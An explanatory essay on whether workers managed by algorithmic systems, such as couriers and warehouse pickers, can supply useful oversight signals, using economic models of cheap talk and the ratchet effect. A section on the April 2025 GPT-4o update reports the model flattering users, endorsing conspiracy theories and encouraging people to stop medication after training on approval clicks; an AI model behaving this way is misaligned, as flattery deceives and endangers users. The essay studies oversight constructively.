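# Can people managed by AI systems serve as a useful source of oversight signal?

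## How AI systems manage people, and what counts as an oversight signal

Algorithmic management is the use of software, including AI, to wholly or partly automate managers' tasks: assigning, monitoring and evaluating work, setting pay, and disciplining people. It began on platforms that connect couriers and drivers with customers. Employers have since brought it into warehouses, call centres, hospitals and, in 2026, a shop run by a language model.

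People managed by these systems complain, appeal against penalties, depart from instructions, find ways around performance measures, and quit. Some of these acts may carry information about faults that the software's builders cannot see in their own data. Others may reflect only a wish for higher pay or an easier day. An oversight signal is information that helps those responsible for an AI system detect and correct its faults, and people disagree about how much of what managed workers do counts as one.

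The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines algorithmic management in much the same way in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The sociologists Stark and Vanden Broeck object to definitions of this kind in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*. They argue that much of what the software does was never a manager's job, and that people and machines make decisions together. When a courier loses work because of a customer's rating, the customer, the engineers and the operator (the platform or employer that runs the system and chooses its goals) have all contributed, so a complaint about "the algorithm" could concern any of them.

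### A courier's shift

Delivery platforms use dispatch software to assign each order to a nearby courier. The Chinese platform Meituan assigns more than 60 million orders a day among more than five million active couriers, and its software solves the assignment problem in seconds, according to *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*.

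Each order comes with a predicted delivery time, usually measured from when the customer places the order to when the rider completes it. Platforms make this prediction mainly with machine learning, according to *STTM* (2024), a paper on forecasting in food delivery. The prediction is both a promise to the customer and a deadline for the courier. Caixin Global's *Meituan offers glimpse into how takeout delivery times are set* (2021) reports Meituan's explanation that it uses several estimates, including one based on the steps of the job, from the kitchen to the customer's address, and another based mainly on distance. Chuang (2020), which translated a long Chinese magazine report on riders, summarises their complaint that the limits kept shrinking as repeated rounds of machine learning pushed for shorter times. A model that learns from completed deliveries can shorten the limits without anyone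 deciding to do so, because couriers hurry to meet each deadline and their faster times are then used to set later ones.

During the ride, the phone reports the courier's position, which works outdoors. *TransLoc*, a paper on locating couriers indoors, points out that platforms typically have no position data inside large multi-floor buildings. Platforms therefore largely can't observe the part of the job between the street door and the customer's door. The courier then taps "delivered", which stops the clock, and the customer may leave a rating.

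Platforms differ, but they usually score couriers on ratings, lateness and refused orders, and the score can affect which orders or shifts a courier gets. The app sets a fee for each order, often based on distance and demand, so couriers may earn nothing for time spent waiting at a restaurant. A run of poor performance usually brings an automated warning, and if it continues, the platform may suspend or close the courier's account. This is called deactivation, and it amounts to dismissal for someone who makes their living through the app.

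### The warehouse

A warehouse picker carries a scanner that shows the next shelf and logs each item. Software uses the log to calculate the picker's scan rate (items per hour) and idle time (gaps between scans that exceed some limit). It compares both with a target and sends the result to a supervisor.

The supervisor can walk over and ask a worker about a gap in the log. A blocked aisle, a torn label and a colleague who needed help all look like idle time there, and a supervisor who hears the reason can cancel the gap before it leads to a penalty. The courier has no such supervisor. But the supervisor, who also has targets to meet, may not pass the explanation on, and the people who maintain the software may never learn that torn labels keep being recorded as idle time.

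### How common such systems are

Estimates vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about which of 15 kinds of tool their firms used. In the United States, 90 per cent of firms used at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. The OECD attributes the high rates to its broad definition, which includes software that records working time, so a firm needs little more than a digital time clock to qualify. Only 14 per cent of firms across all six countries had tools that sanction poor performance.

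Workers give a more modest picture. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed 70,316 people in all 27 member states, asking whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did a manager's job at their workplace. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 24 per cent of EU workers have their schedules allocated automatically and 21 per cent their tasks. Harsher practices are less common. In the full report, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found that 7 per cent can lose shifts automatically if their score falls too low, 5 per cent work at a pace set by a device, and 4 per cent receive work according to online customer ratings. Their main analysis excludes the self-employed, including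 many couriers.

The newest figures come from the Commission's October 2026 Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent use AI or algorithmic management. The poll counted the two together, so the figure includes firms that use AI only to answer customers. EUbusiness reports that 36 per cent of all the companies interviewed monitor performance with these tools, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives the 36 per cent as a share of the companies that already use them. The Brussels Times' version fits the other figures better, because the same list puts customer service at 47 per cent, which is more than the 42 per cent that use the tools at all. On that reading, about 15 per cent of the companies polled monitor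 performance this way.

In the same poll, 90 per cent of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated. The warehouse, with its supervisor, is therefore more typical than the courier's app. However, these figures do not show how much supervisors correct the software's decisions. The OECD found that 27 per cent of managers who use such tools reported that the logic of the software's decisions was hard to follow, and 28 per cent reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions.

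### Misspecified by whose standard?

A system's objective is what its builders set it to maximise or minimise, such as deliveries per hour. A measure is the recorded quantity that stands in for what the operator wants. For example, an operator may use scans per hour to represent useful work, or a tap on "delivered" to represent the customer receiving the meal. Either the objective or the measure can be wrong while the other is right. An operator may rightly want meals to arrive on time but record only whether the taps were on time, or may record speed accurately when speed was the wrong goal.

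An objective is misspecified when a system that pursues it departs from a stated standard. The term is meaningless without that standard, which might be the operator's own aims, the law, or the interests of the people affected. The same software can meet one of these standards and fail another.

The think tank behind CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025) argues that what matters is what the software optimises and who decides it. Most systems, it observes, encode the employer's constraints: staffing rules, predicted demand, cost ceilings. CEPS would add workers' criteria to the same calculation. In its simplest form the software would then choose the plan *x* that minimises

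C(x) + w · B(x)

where C is the cost to the operator, B the burden on workers, and w the weight that somebody has decided to give that burden. Many present systems in effect set w to zero. By the operator's standard nothing need be wrong with that. By the workers' standard a great deal may be.

A system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, as the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. The legal standard also depends on the kind of job, since the EU's Platform Work Directive protects platform workers but not people in conventional employment.

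### What lies behind a grievance

If a courier writes, "I got a penalty for a late order and it wasn't my fault," this could mean at least three things.

It could be a case error, which is a wrong decision about one person based on an incorrect fact. For example, the restaurant may have logged the meal as ready ten minutes before it was. The objective was sound, and the remedy is to correct the record and lift the penalty.

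The penalty could reflect a misspecified objective. In that case, the facts are right, but the rule that turned them into a penalty conflicts with the law or with a standard the operator or the couriers hold. Lifting one penalty doesn't help the next courier, so somebody has to change the rule.

In other cases, there is a conflict of interest, and the system does what the operator wants but harms the worker. If the operator has decided that the extra meals sold through tight deadlines outweigh the loss of couriers, the penalty is intentional. The worker's complaint may be entirely justified, but it does not reveal a fault by the operator's standard. It belongs in a negotiation or before a regulator who applies a different standard.

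A problem can move from one category to another. Twenty case errors of the same kind suggest a bad rule. If the operator learns about an omission and keeps it because it saves money, the omission changes from a mistake into a conflict of interest, even though the software and the wording of the complaint stay the same. So anyone reading complaints needs to know something about the operator's aims as well as the courier's experience.

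### The signals and their price

| Signal | What the worker does | What it costs the worker | What the operator's records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Tells support, a supervisor or a union that something is wrong | Unpaid minutes, and perhaps a name as a troublemaker | A message in the worker's own words |
| Appeal | Asks the operator to overturn a particular decision | Time to gather evidence, often while the penalty is already cutting income | A case with an outcome |
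| Deviation | Departs from an instruction, for example by taking a larger box or another route | A lower score, if the software treats the departure as disobedience | A mismatch between instruction and action, usually without a reason |
| Gaming | Raises measured performance or pay without producing what the measure stands for | Little at the time; possibly the job, on discovery | Good performance |
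| Quitting | Leaves | The income, and whatever standing the old ratings gave | An inactive account |
| Strike | Stops work together with others | Lost pay, the effort of organising, the risk of reprisals | A sudden shortage of workers, usually with public demands |

Unlike complaints, appeals and strikes, deviations and resignations aren't addressed to anyone, so an observer has to infer what they mean. A courier who stops logging in may have given up on meeting the deadlines or found a better job, and the inactive account looks the same either way.

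What people must give up to send a signal can make it more or less useful. People rarely strike over minor complaints, so a strike is hard to dismiss. But the same sacrifice keeps many people with good grounds for complaint quiet, especially those who cannot afford to lose an hour's pay. Gaming the system differs from the other signals because it benefits the person doing it, and it works only as long as the operator does not notice.

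### The tower-block example

A hypothetical platform sets delivery times by dividing distance by a constant speed of 15 kilometres an hour, so it allows 12 minutes from pick-up to handover for an order three kilometres away. This is accurate for houses, where couriers take 11 minutes to cover the distance and one more at the door. In a tower block, waiting for the lift, riding up and walking along the corridor take seven minutes instead of one. The delivery then takes 18 minutes, but the platform still allows 12 because its formula doesn't account for lifts or stairs.

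Some couriers deliver honestly but run six minutes late at certain buildings. Their individual records make them look slow. Only someone who sorts the late orders by building will see that they are punctual elsewhere.

Other couriers complain to the operator. A complaint can explain why an order was late, which the delivery data can't show, but it takes the courier time to write, and the operator sees it as one courier's excuse for a single late order.

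A third group of couriers taps "delivered" in the lobby at minute 12 and then waits for the lift, so their records show no delay. If four couriers in ten do this and the other six run six minutes late, the average recorded delay falls from 6 minutes to 3.6. The deadline then looks less wrong than it is, and a model trained on those records would learn the same error.

One missing term has led to lateness, complaints and false timestamps. If the operator wants to keep its promises to customers, the objective is misspecified by the operator's standard, because the system sets deadlines from a bad estimate and then pushes couriers to meet them. *TransLoc* notes that the platform may also owe customers a fee for overdue orders. The objective is misspecified by the couriers' standard regardless of what the operator wants.

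The platform is invented, but its formula is plausible. *Joint Infrastructure Planning and Order Assignment for On-Demand Food-Delivery Services* (2025) uses distance over constant speed as a simplifying assumption in a research model. Companies that run real platforms know more about delivery times. Meituan, for example, has studied how long its riders spend on stairs and how their speed differs between lower and higher floors, according to KrASIA's *The process of food delivery services*. Even so, in 2020 the company added eight minutes to its dispatch times after a public backlash over the risks riders were taking. The extra time was meant to let riders wait for lifts and slow down at crossroads, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meituan, Ele.me relax food delivery time targets after backlash over risky conditions*.

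A more dangerous omission was the time riders spent stopped at red lights. Delivery apps used to make no allowance for it, Sixth Tone reports, and riders began running the lights to arrive on time. If a rider ran a light and arrived on time, the delivery record showed nothing wrong. Meituan's newer system records the wait and extends the deadline by that amount.

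## The case for listening to the people who are managed

People who want operators to listen to managed workers argue that workers know things the operator's software doesn't record. A rider who waited at a red light knows why an order was late, for example, but the delivery record shows only that it was late. If the software optimizes a misspecified objective and the damage shows up in a recorded quantity, such as deliveries per hour, somebody will probably notice and fix it. The faults that last tend to be those whose damage isn't recorded. Managed people encounter that damage every working day and lose income or get injured because of it, so they have information the operator lacks and a reason to pass it on.

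Enriquez and Anttila (2025), in *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*, give three everyday examples. A driver knows that the road on the suggested route is blocked. A courier gets too little time to cycle up a steep hill. Scheduling software puts too few people on the opening shift because it doesn't count all the work of opening. In each case, they argue, asking a worker would have shown that the plan wasn't feasible. The employer also loses when the van gets stuck or the shop opens late, so these plans fail by the operator's own standard.

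CEPS says such gaps arise because employers' systems concentrate on speed, throughput and cost, in part because these are easy to measure. Without workers' knowledge of the job, the software gets "good performance" wrong. Administrative data alone can't show some of what is missing, such as whether workers think their schedule is fair.

### Exit and voice

The best-known terms for this argument come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. People who are unhappy with a firm, a school or a government can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Managers who lose people learn that something is wrong, but not what it is.

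In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay with the same main title as the book, Hirschman (1980) decided that he had been too timid in recommending voice. One of his new reasons was that producers can be as ignorant as their customers. Parents find it hard to judge the quality of day care, and providers have no clear standards to work from either. The producer therefore needs educating, and a complaint does this better than a silent departure because it contains more detail. Operators of software that manages people are arguably in the same position, since the technology spread before anyone knew much about how to manage people with it.

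Exit can even fail to show that people are unhappy. Hirschman described customers who keep switching between equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. Couriers who move between delivery apps could have the same effect, leaving every platform with a steady number of active accounts. Enriquez and Anttila write that employers such as Amazon have gone through so many workers that they are running out of people to hire. Such a shortage makes exit visible, but only late, and it doesn't show which rule drove people away.

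Complaining burdens the person who does it, but if it succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who kept quiet, so each person is tempted to leave it to somebody else. Hirschman thought this mattered less when the public interest was at stake, because people can then find taking part rewarding in itself. He expected customers to stop buying a food if it began to taste worse, but to protest if it became a health hazard. By that reasoning, couriers should speak up more readily about dangerous deadlines than about a dull shift.

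Trade unions also give workers a way to speak up. In 1984 the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that much of what unions do is carry workers' complaints to management, and that this reduces costly staff turnover. A union also spreads the burden of speaking up and makes it harder to single out one person.

### From a right to appeal to a source of information

A separate tradition in writing on automated decisions deals with contestability, which means designing a system so that people can challenge its decisions. It draws heavily on European data protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human intervene. Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) treats such intervention as a way for people to protect their rights and interests. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), Almada requires at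 minimum that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a particular decision.

Most people understand contestability as a protection for individuals. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to a discussion paper on AI and found that respondents saw it this way and emphasised human review. In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues asked social media users to help design a better way to challenge moderation decisions. The users asked for representation, clearer communication and compassion.

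An operator could provide all of this, lifting one penalty after another, without learning anything about its rules. Kluttz, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) go further in *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems*, arguing that designing for contestability can help reveal a system's built-in values and fit the system to the setting in which people use it. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), writing about professionals in *Shaping Our Tools*, want governance that supports continuing criticism of a system as well as intervention in the moment.

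*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) develops a statistical method for pooling reports. It observes that research on fairness in machine learning mostly treats a person's experience as grounds for changing that person's outcome, and seldom uses many people's experiences to judge the system.

### Users who audit by accident

The best-documented examples of people finding faults that experts missed come from consumer software. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed and investigated harmful behaviour during their ordinary use of software. In 2020, a researcher posted a photograph of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped the colleague out. Other users posted test images, compared results and challenged one another's explanations. Twitter had tested the software for bias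 before deploying it, but the testers had not anticipated how people would use it.

Shen and colleagues give two main reasons why formal audits miss such things. Some behaviour appears, or becomes recognisably harmful, only in a particular setting, and auditors may lack the background to know where to look. One team spent months working on gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software and learned only after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. Both reasons also apply to work managed by AI. For example, an engineer who has never carried a meal up a tower block may not think to test how the system handles lifts.

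Some of the people in these cases were close to being workers. Small business owners noticed that their Yelp pages weren't showing good reviews prominently, and suspected the site of bias against firms that didn't buy advertising. They shared their experiences on Yelp's forums, and lawsuits followed. Video makers tested whether YouTube's software was cutting off advertising income from LGBTQ+ content. Like couriers, they depended for income on a system they couldn't inspect.

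Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more. Their collection is good evidence that ordinary users can find faults that experts miss. It can't show how often users suspect a fault that isn't there, because a false alarm that nobody followed up would rarely have made the news.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience with it to an administrator, who would pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. Its main argument is that individual reports reveal "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody thought to test for. Someone has to imagine a failure before writing a test for it, but anyone who runs into a failure can report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point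 about regulators, who can learn of new risks from such reports without listing the harms in advance.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Dai and colleagues open with an unusually fast-moving case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained online that the new version was annoying, and some showed it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

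OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's own checks failed to catch sycophancy in a model update. The updated model tended to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts or encouraging their anger. Tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the favourable results.

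This case fits the argument almost exactly, because people outside the company ran into a harm that the operator didn't measure. The harm was also a fault by OpenAI's own standard, since its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. The company needed information and wanted to act once it had it.

However, users' feedback had probably also helped cause the trouble. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. It admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case supports listening to complaints much more than training on approval, because a written complaint could explain what was wrong with an answer, while a click recorded only whether the answer had pleased somebody.

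It is less certain how much the complaints contributed to the withdrawal. Dai and colleagues call them essential, but OpenAI mentions user feedback along with early usage and internal signals, and doesn't separate their effects.

The fault was also unusually easy to publicise because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Dai and colleagues contrast it with stories posted on Reddit around the same time about people who developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines but brought no similarly swift response. The problem was harder to fix, and Dai and colleagues suspect that a series of personal stories was also less persuasive than a large number of similar posts.

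### Why workers are in a different position

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. They could complain without risking their income, and most could switch to another chatbot. They had all received the same update within two days, so they could compare the model's behaviour before and after and show others the answers they objected to. A courier, by contrast, sees only their own orders and can't repeat yesterday's delivery with a longer deadline. If delivery time limits shrink by a few seconds a week, there is no release date on which everyone notices the change.

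A delivery platform also has more power over a courier than OpenAI had over its users, because it controls the courier's income. OpenAI had a commercial reason to satisfy the users who complained, but the platform's paying customer is the person waiting for the meal, who may be happy with the deadline.

In Hirschman's terms, people have more reason to use voice, or complain, when leaving is hard. But managers listen partly because people might leave. A courier with no other work therefore has more reason to complain but can't credibly threaten to quit.

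In other ways workers make better observers than users do. They perform the same task hundreds of times and know what a sensible instruction looks like. Some of the gig workers Enriquez and Anttila interviewed also preferred being managed by software to having the human managers of their earlier low-wage jobs, because the rules were more consistent and they could set their own hours. If one of these workers complains about a deadline, it is probably not because they dislike the system in general.

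### What has to be true

The argument depends on workers being able to notice the fault. A courier can see that a delivery limit leaves no time to take the lift, but could work for years without noticing that the software gives women fewer well-paid orders, because seeing that requires many people's records. Workers' experiences also vary. In Enriquez and Anttila's interviews, the American workers who felt they had somewhat more control than in other jobs were those who had never dealt with deactivation.

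Workers must then report what they see. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey by the researcher Myers West in which 245 users chose not to appeal. Some didn't know how to and others expected no response, and both reasons are unrelated to whether the decision was right.

Even a large number of reports is useless as evidence of a fault unless people report more often when the fault is there than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio expresses this condition:

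LR = P(report | fault) / P(report | no fault)

The numerator is the probability of a report if the fault exists, and the denominator is the probability of a report if there is no fault. Multiplying the odds of a fault before the report by this ratio gives the odds after the report. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises them.

Suppose a platform delivers to 2,000 buildings, and its time limit is too short for an honest delivery at 200 of them (10 per cent). The platform doesn't know which ones, so it checks whether each building gets at least one complaint in a month.

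| Chance of a complaint (bad limit / sound limit) | Bad limits with a complaint | Sound limits with a complaint | Likelihood ratio | Chance the limit is bad, given a complaint | Chance the limit is bad, given none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 5% | 60 | 90 | 6 | 40% | 7.6% |
| 30% / 30% | 60 | 540 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3% / 0.5% | 6 | 9 | 6 | 40% | 9.8% |

With the first pattern, a complaint raises the chance that the building's limit is bad from 10 to 40 per cent. That is a good reason to send somebody to look at the building, but not enough to change the limit automatically. With the second, couriers' complaints cover four times as many buildings, but the platform learns nothing from them because couriers complain just as readily where the limit is sound.

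In the third pattern, nine out of ten complaints disappear, as might happen if couriers became afraid to speak. Each remaining complaint is as informative as before, but the platform now hears about only 6 of the 200 bad limits. A lack of complaints about a building barely changes the odds that its limit is bad, so an operator that receives few complaints can't conclude that its limits are sound.

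The ratio can also fall below 1. If the flattering version of ChatGPT drew fewer thumbs-down clicks than a sound version would have, a low count of those clicks would have made OpenAI more confident in a faulty model. For couriers, the greater worry is the ratio's denominator, which is how often they complain about fair limits. Most would welcome more time at every building, so they may complain even when the limit is fair. The more often they do, the weaker a complaint is as evidence that a limit is unfair.

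## Two cases against relying on them: self-interest and control

According to economic theory, a listener can often learn little from people who have a reason to exaggerate, such as couriers hoping for longer limits. Many labour scholars have a different worry, that employers use what workers reveal to tighten control over them. These scholars think workers are therefore wise to keep quiet.

### What a biased courier can convey

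*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The message affects them only through that decision, and the receiver can't check it, which economists call cheap talk. If the two want different things, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

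An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through the simplest version, which fits the tower-block example. Let t be the extra time a building needs, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (ten minutes). The courier knows t. The platform knows only that every value is equally likely, and it chooses an allowance y. The platform wants y to equal t and loses (y − t)². The courier wants y to equal t + b, where b is a small bias toward more time, and loses (y − t − b)². The courier doesn't want unlimited time, because a platform that allowed an hour for every meal would lose its customers.

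Exact reporting can't last, because if the platform believed every figure, each courier would gain by claiming t + b, and the platform would learn to distrust the figures.

Rough reports can stay honest even when the courier is somewhat biased. Suppose b is 0.1, so the courier would like one minute more than the building needs. The courier says only "short" or "long", with the dividing line at 0.3, or three minutes. The platform allows the middle of the reported range, which is 1.5 minutes for "short" and 6.5 for "long". At a building that needs exactly three minutes, the courier would like four, which is 2.5 minutes away from either allowance. At a building that needs less than three, the courier prefers the lower allowance and so has no reason to lie. The "long" range has to be wider than the "short" one so that a false report of "long" brings more time than even a biased courier wants.

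The same reasoning makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the extra lengths add up to

4b(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = 2N(N − 1)b

and they must fit into a total length of 1. The number of messages that the platform can usefully tell apart is therefore the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Bias b | Extra time the courier wants | Distinguishable messages | Dividing lines | Typical error in the allowance |
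|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Unlimited | None needed | 0 |
| 0.02 | 12 seconds | 5 | 0.4, 1.6, 3.6 and 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 0.1 | 1 minute | 2 | 3 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 0.25 | 2.5 minutes | 1, which tells the platform nothing | None | 2.9 minutes |

The typical error here is the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. Even small disagreements make a courier's reports much less useful. A courier who wants one extra minute can tell the platform little more than whether the lift is slow. If the courier wants 2.5 extra minutes, the platform does just as well by ignoring the reports and allowing five minutes everywhere.

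Couriers lose from this too. The platform corrects for their bias, so the average time it allows equals the average time they need, and exaggerating gets them no extra time overall. Both sides do best when couriers can send as many distinguishable messages as their bias permits.

Communication may still fail, whatever the couriers' bias, because there is also an equilibrium (a pair of habits that neither side gains by changing) in which the platform ignores every message. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Couriers have no reason to word their messages carefully if the platform ignores them, and the platform is right to ignore messages that are written carelessly. An operator that finds couriers' complaints worthless therefore can't conclude that the couriers are too biased to be useful, since they may have learned that nobody reads what they write.

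### Time spent pleading

Persuasion also takes time that people could spend working. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1988) considers workers who can't easily change jobs and whose contracts don't compensate them for later decisions that hurt them. If managers have discretion over those decisions, the people affected will waste working hours trying to influence the managers. Suppose ten couriers want the two best Friday shifts and each spends an hour making a case to the scheduler. Together they spend ten hours without increasing the number of good shifts.

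Milgrom's remedy is to limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect who gets what but matter little to the organisation. *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) applies the idea to any central authority, public or private. According to the notes on the chapter at adambrown.info, it argues that a central authority's power to intervene invites costly attempts to influence it, and that organisations should weigh this cost against the benefits of centralising. *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013) likewise explains how rigid practices that look inefficient can be the best response to such attempts. On this reasoning, an app that accepts no excuses has an advantage over a supervisor whom workers can persuade.

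This argument is more convincing for Friday shifts than for lifts. It matters little to the platform which courier works on Friday, but if its time limit is six minutes too short at every tower block, it will break its promises to customers. The platform can also keep a rigid rule for sharing out shifts and still read what couriers write about the delivery formula.

### Is there anything new to oversee?

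Some critics deny that algorithmic management is a distinct practice. In a 2026 article, the economics website Econlib calls it a frightening label for things businesses have always done, such as monitoring performance, offering incentives and tracking work. Econlib argues that a business wants the best service for the lowest price, while a contractor wants the highest price for the least effort. Since the business can't tell a contractor how to do the job, it watches the results and pays extra for good ones. Econlib compares this to paying for delivery confirmation on a parcel, which nobody regards as controlling the carrier. It adds that, according to the 2015 paper that coined the term, matching software, customer ratings and surge pricing kept drivers mostly happy.

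The article is about who counts as an employee under American law, and it welcomes a February 2026 proposal by the US Department of Labor to drop "technological" monitoring from the definition of control. Its argument also bears on oversight. If the software is ordinary monitoring, complaints about it may be grumbling by people who don't like being watched, and there is no need for a special system to collect them.

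Econlib accepts, however, that a business exercises control when it uses the data to evaluate, pay or punish a worker, and a courier's app does all three. How long a practice has existed also has little to do with whether workers can see where it goes wrong.

### Reports that cost something or come with proof

The bleak results for cheap talk depend on messages being free and impossible to check. If either condition changes, biased people can convey more.

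The MIT lecture contrasts cheap talk with signalling, in which people convey information through costly actions, such as going to college. Signalling works when the action is more worthwhile for people with something true to convey. For example, a courier who loses money at the same building every day may find it worth an hour to document the fault, but one who just wants a longer break probably won't.

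Proof helps even more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Silence then becomes informative. Suppose couriers can scan one code in the lobby and another at the customer's door, and the platform allows five extra minutes, the average, to anyone who sends no scans. Couriers who need more than five minutes will send their scans. The platform can then infer that the rest need less than five, and cut their allowance to 2.5. Now couriers who need between 2.5 and five minutes have a reason to send scans too. This continues until almost every courier has disclosed the real time, even though they would all prefer a longer allowance.

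But this depends on everyone having a way to prove their claims. Indoors, a courier who waited a long time but can't prove it would look just like one who didn't have to wait. Couriers can't fix that themselves, because the operator decides whether to put up the codes.

An operator can also learn more from cheap talk by asking for comparisons. The economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that an expert who talks about several things at once can make credible comparisons between them, even if the expert wants the same outcome whatever the facts. A platform has little reason to believe a courier who asks for more time everywhere. But if it asks which of two buildings takes longer, the courier can only make a case for one by weakening the case for the other, so the temptations to exaggerate offset each other. The platform still needs to know roughly what the courier wants, because someone who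 delivers mostly to one tower has a reason to name that tower however fast its lifts are.

Asking more people for a number doesn't solve the problem. If the platform averages the estimates of a thousand couriers, each estimate barely moves the result, so a courier who wants to move it has to exaggerate more. A yes-or-no question leaves less room to exaggerate.

### Why workers hide what they know

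If algorithmic management is old monitoring under a new name, older workplaces can show how it affects workers' willingness to share what they know. The sociologist Donald Roy observed a Chicago machine shop as a participant and described it in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop paid by the piece, and Roy found that the work group held back production day after day.

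On jobs with generous rates, machine operators stopped at an agreed ceiling so that management wouldn't find out how easy the work was. On jobs where the rate was so tight that effort hardly raised their pay, they slowed down. The slowdown was evidence of a bad rate, whereas the ceiling hid a rate that was too high by the firm's standard. A manager who saw only the output figures would have had trouble telling the two apart.

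The ceiling comes from what economists call the ratchet effect. A target rises once workers show they can beat it, so workers who expect this avoid beating it by much.

Suppose a warehouse picker with a target of 100 items an hour discovers that the software lists the shelves in a poor order. By rearranging the list, the picker can collect 100 items in 48 minutes. That leaves 12 minutes of rest an hour, or 32 hours over a month of 160 working hours. If the picker works through those 12 minutes instead, the scanner will record 125 items an hour.

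Suppose the operator responds by making 125 the new target. The picker earns the same wage but loses the spare minutes, and colleagues who don't know the trick start to miss the target. A one-off $200 bonus for the suggestion would pay $6.25 for each hour of rest lost in the first month, and nothing for the hours lost after that. So the picker says nothing, the software keeps sending everyone else to the shelves in the wrong order, and the operator never learns of a fault it would want to correct.

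Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, tested this in a laboratory at Texas Tech University. Participants did a simple task for piece rates over two periods. One group had a fixed rate, which showed how much people produced with no reason to hold back. Others knew that high output in the first period would lower their rate in the second. People held back substantially when the cut depended on their own output, but hardly at all when it depended on the output of a whole group, apparently because each person left the restraint to others. When group members could talk beforehand, they did hold back. People who had restricted their output were also less productive later, probably because they had practised less.

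Work managed by software can resemble either setting. A warehouse scanner measures each picker separately, which gives each one a reason to hide a faster way of working. A model that learns delivery times from everybody's trips is more like the group condition. No single rider can keep the time limits from shrinking by slowing down, so each one hurries and the limits shrink, as the Chinese riders complained. Riders who share a group chat might be able to slow down together.

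Outside the laboratory, the ratchet effect is hard to measure because researchers rarely know how much workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew describe four earlier experiments. Three found people holding back, including one at a tree-planting firm. The fourth found little sign of it, but the participants who played managers seldom raised the quotas of productive workers, so workers had little reason to fear a higher quota. How much workers hold back seems to depend a good deal on what they expect management to do.

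### Bargaining power instead of a feedback form

Some labour scholars think workers have good reason to expect harm from AI management systems. In *Algorithmic Management*, a radical critique, the labour lawyer Adams (2024) argues that firms have always invested in technology both to coordinate work and to limit workers' ability to resist, and that these systems are the latest example. People generate data by doing their jobs, and employers take it without paying for it and can use it to develop new means of control.

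Adams also argues that the software changes how workers fight back by isolating them from one another, making disruptive acts easier to punish and hiding the reasons for decisions. Resistance tends to shrink to individuals gaming the software for their own benefit, which does little for anyone else. There are exceptions, such as workers who share what they have learned about how an algorithm behaves.

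For people who reason this way, a better reporting channel could leave workers worse off. In the formula C(x) + w · B(x) from the opening section, a feedback form can help the operator estimate B, the burden on workers, but it doesn't raise w, the weight the operator gives that burden. If w is zero, the operator will use a detailed account of where couriers gain and lose minutes only to cut costs.

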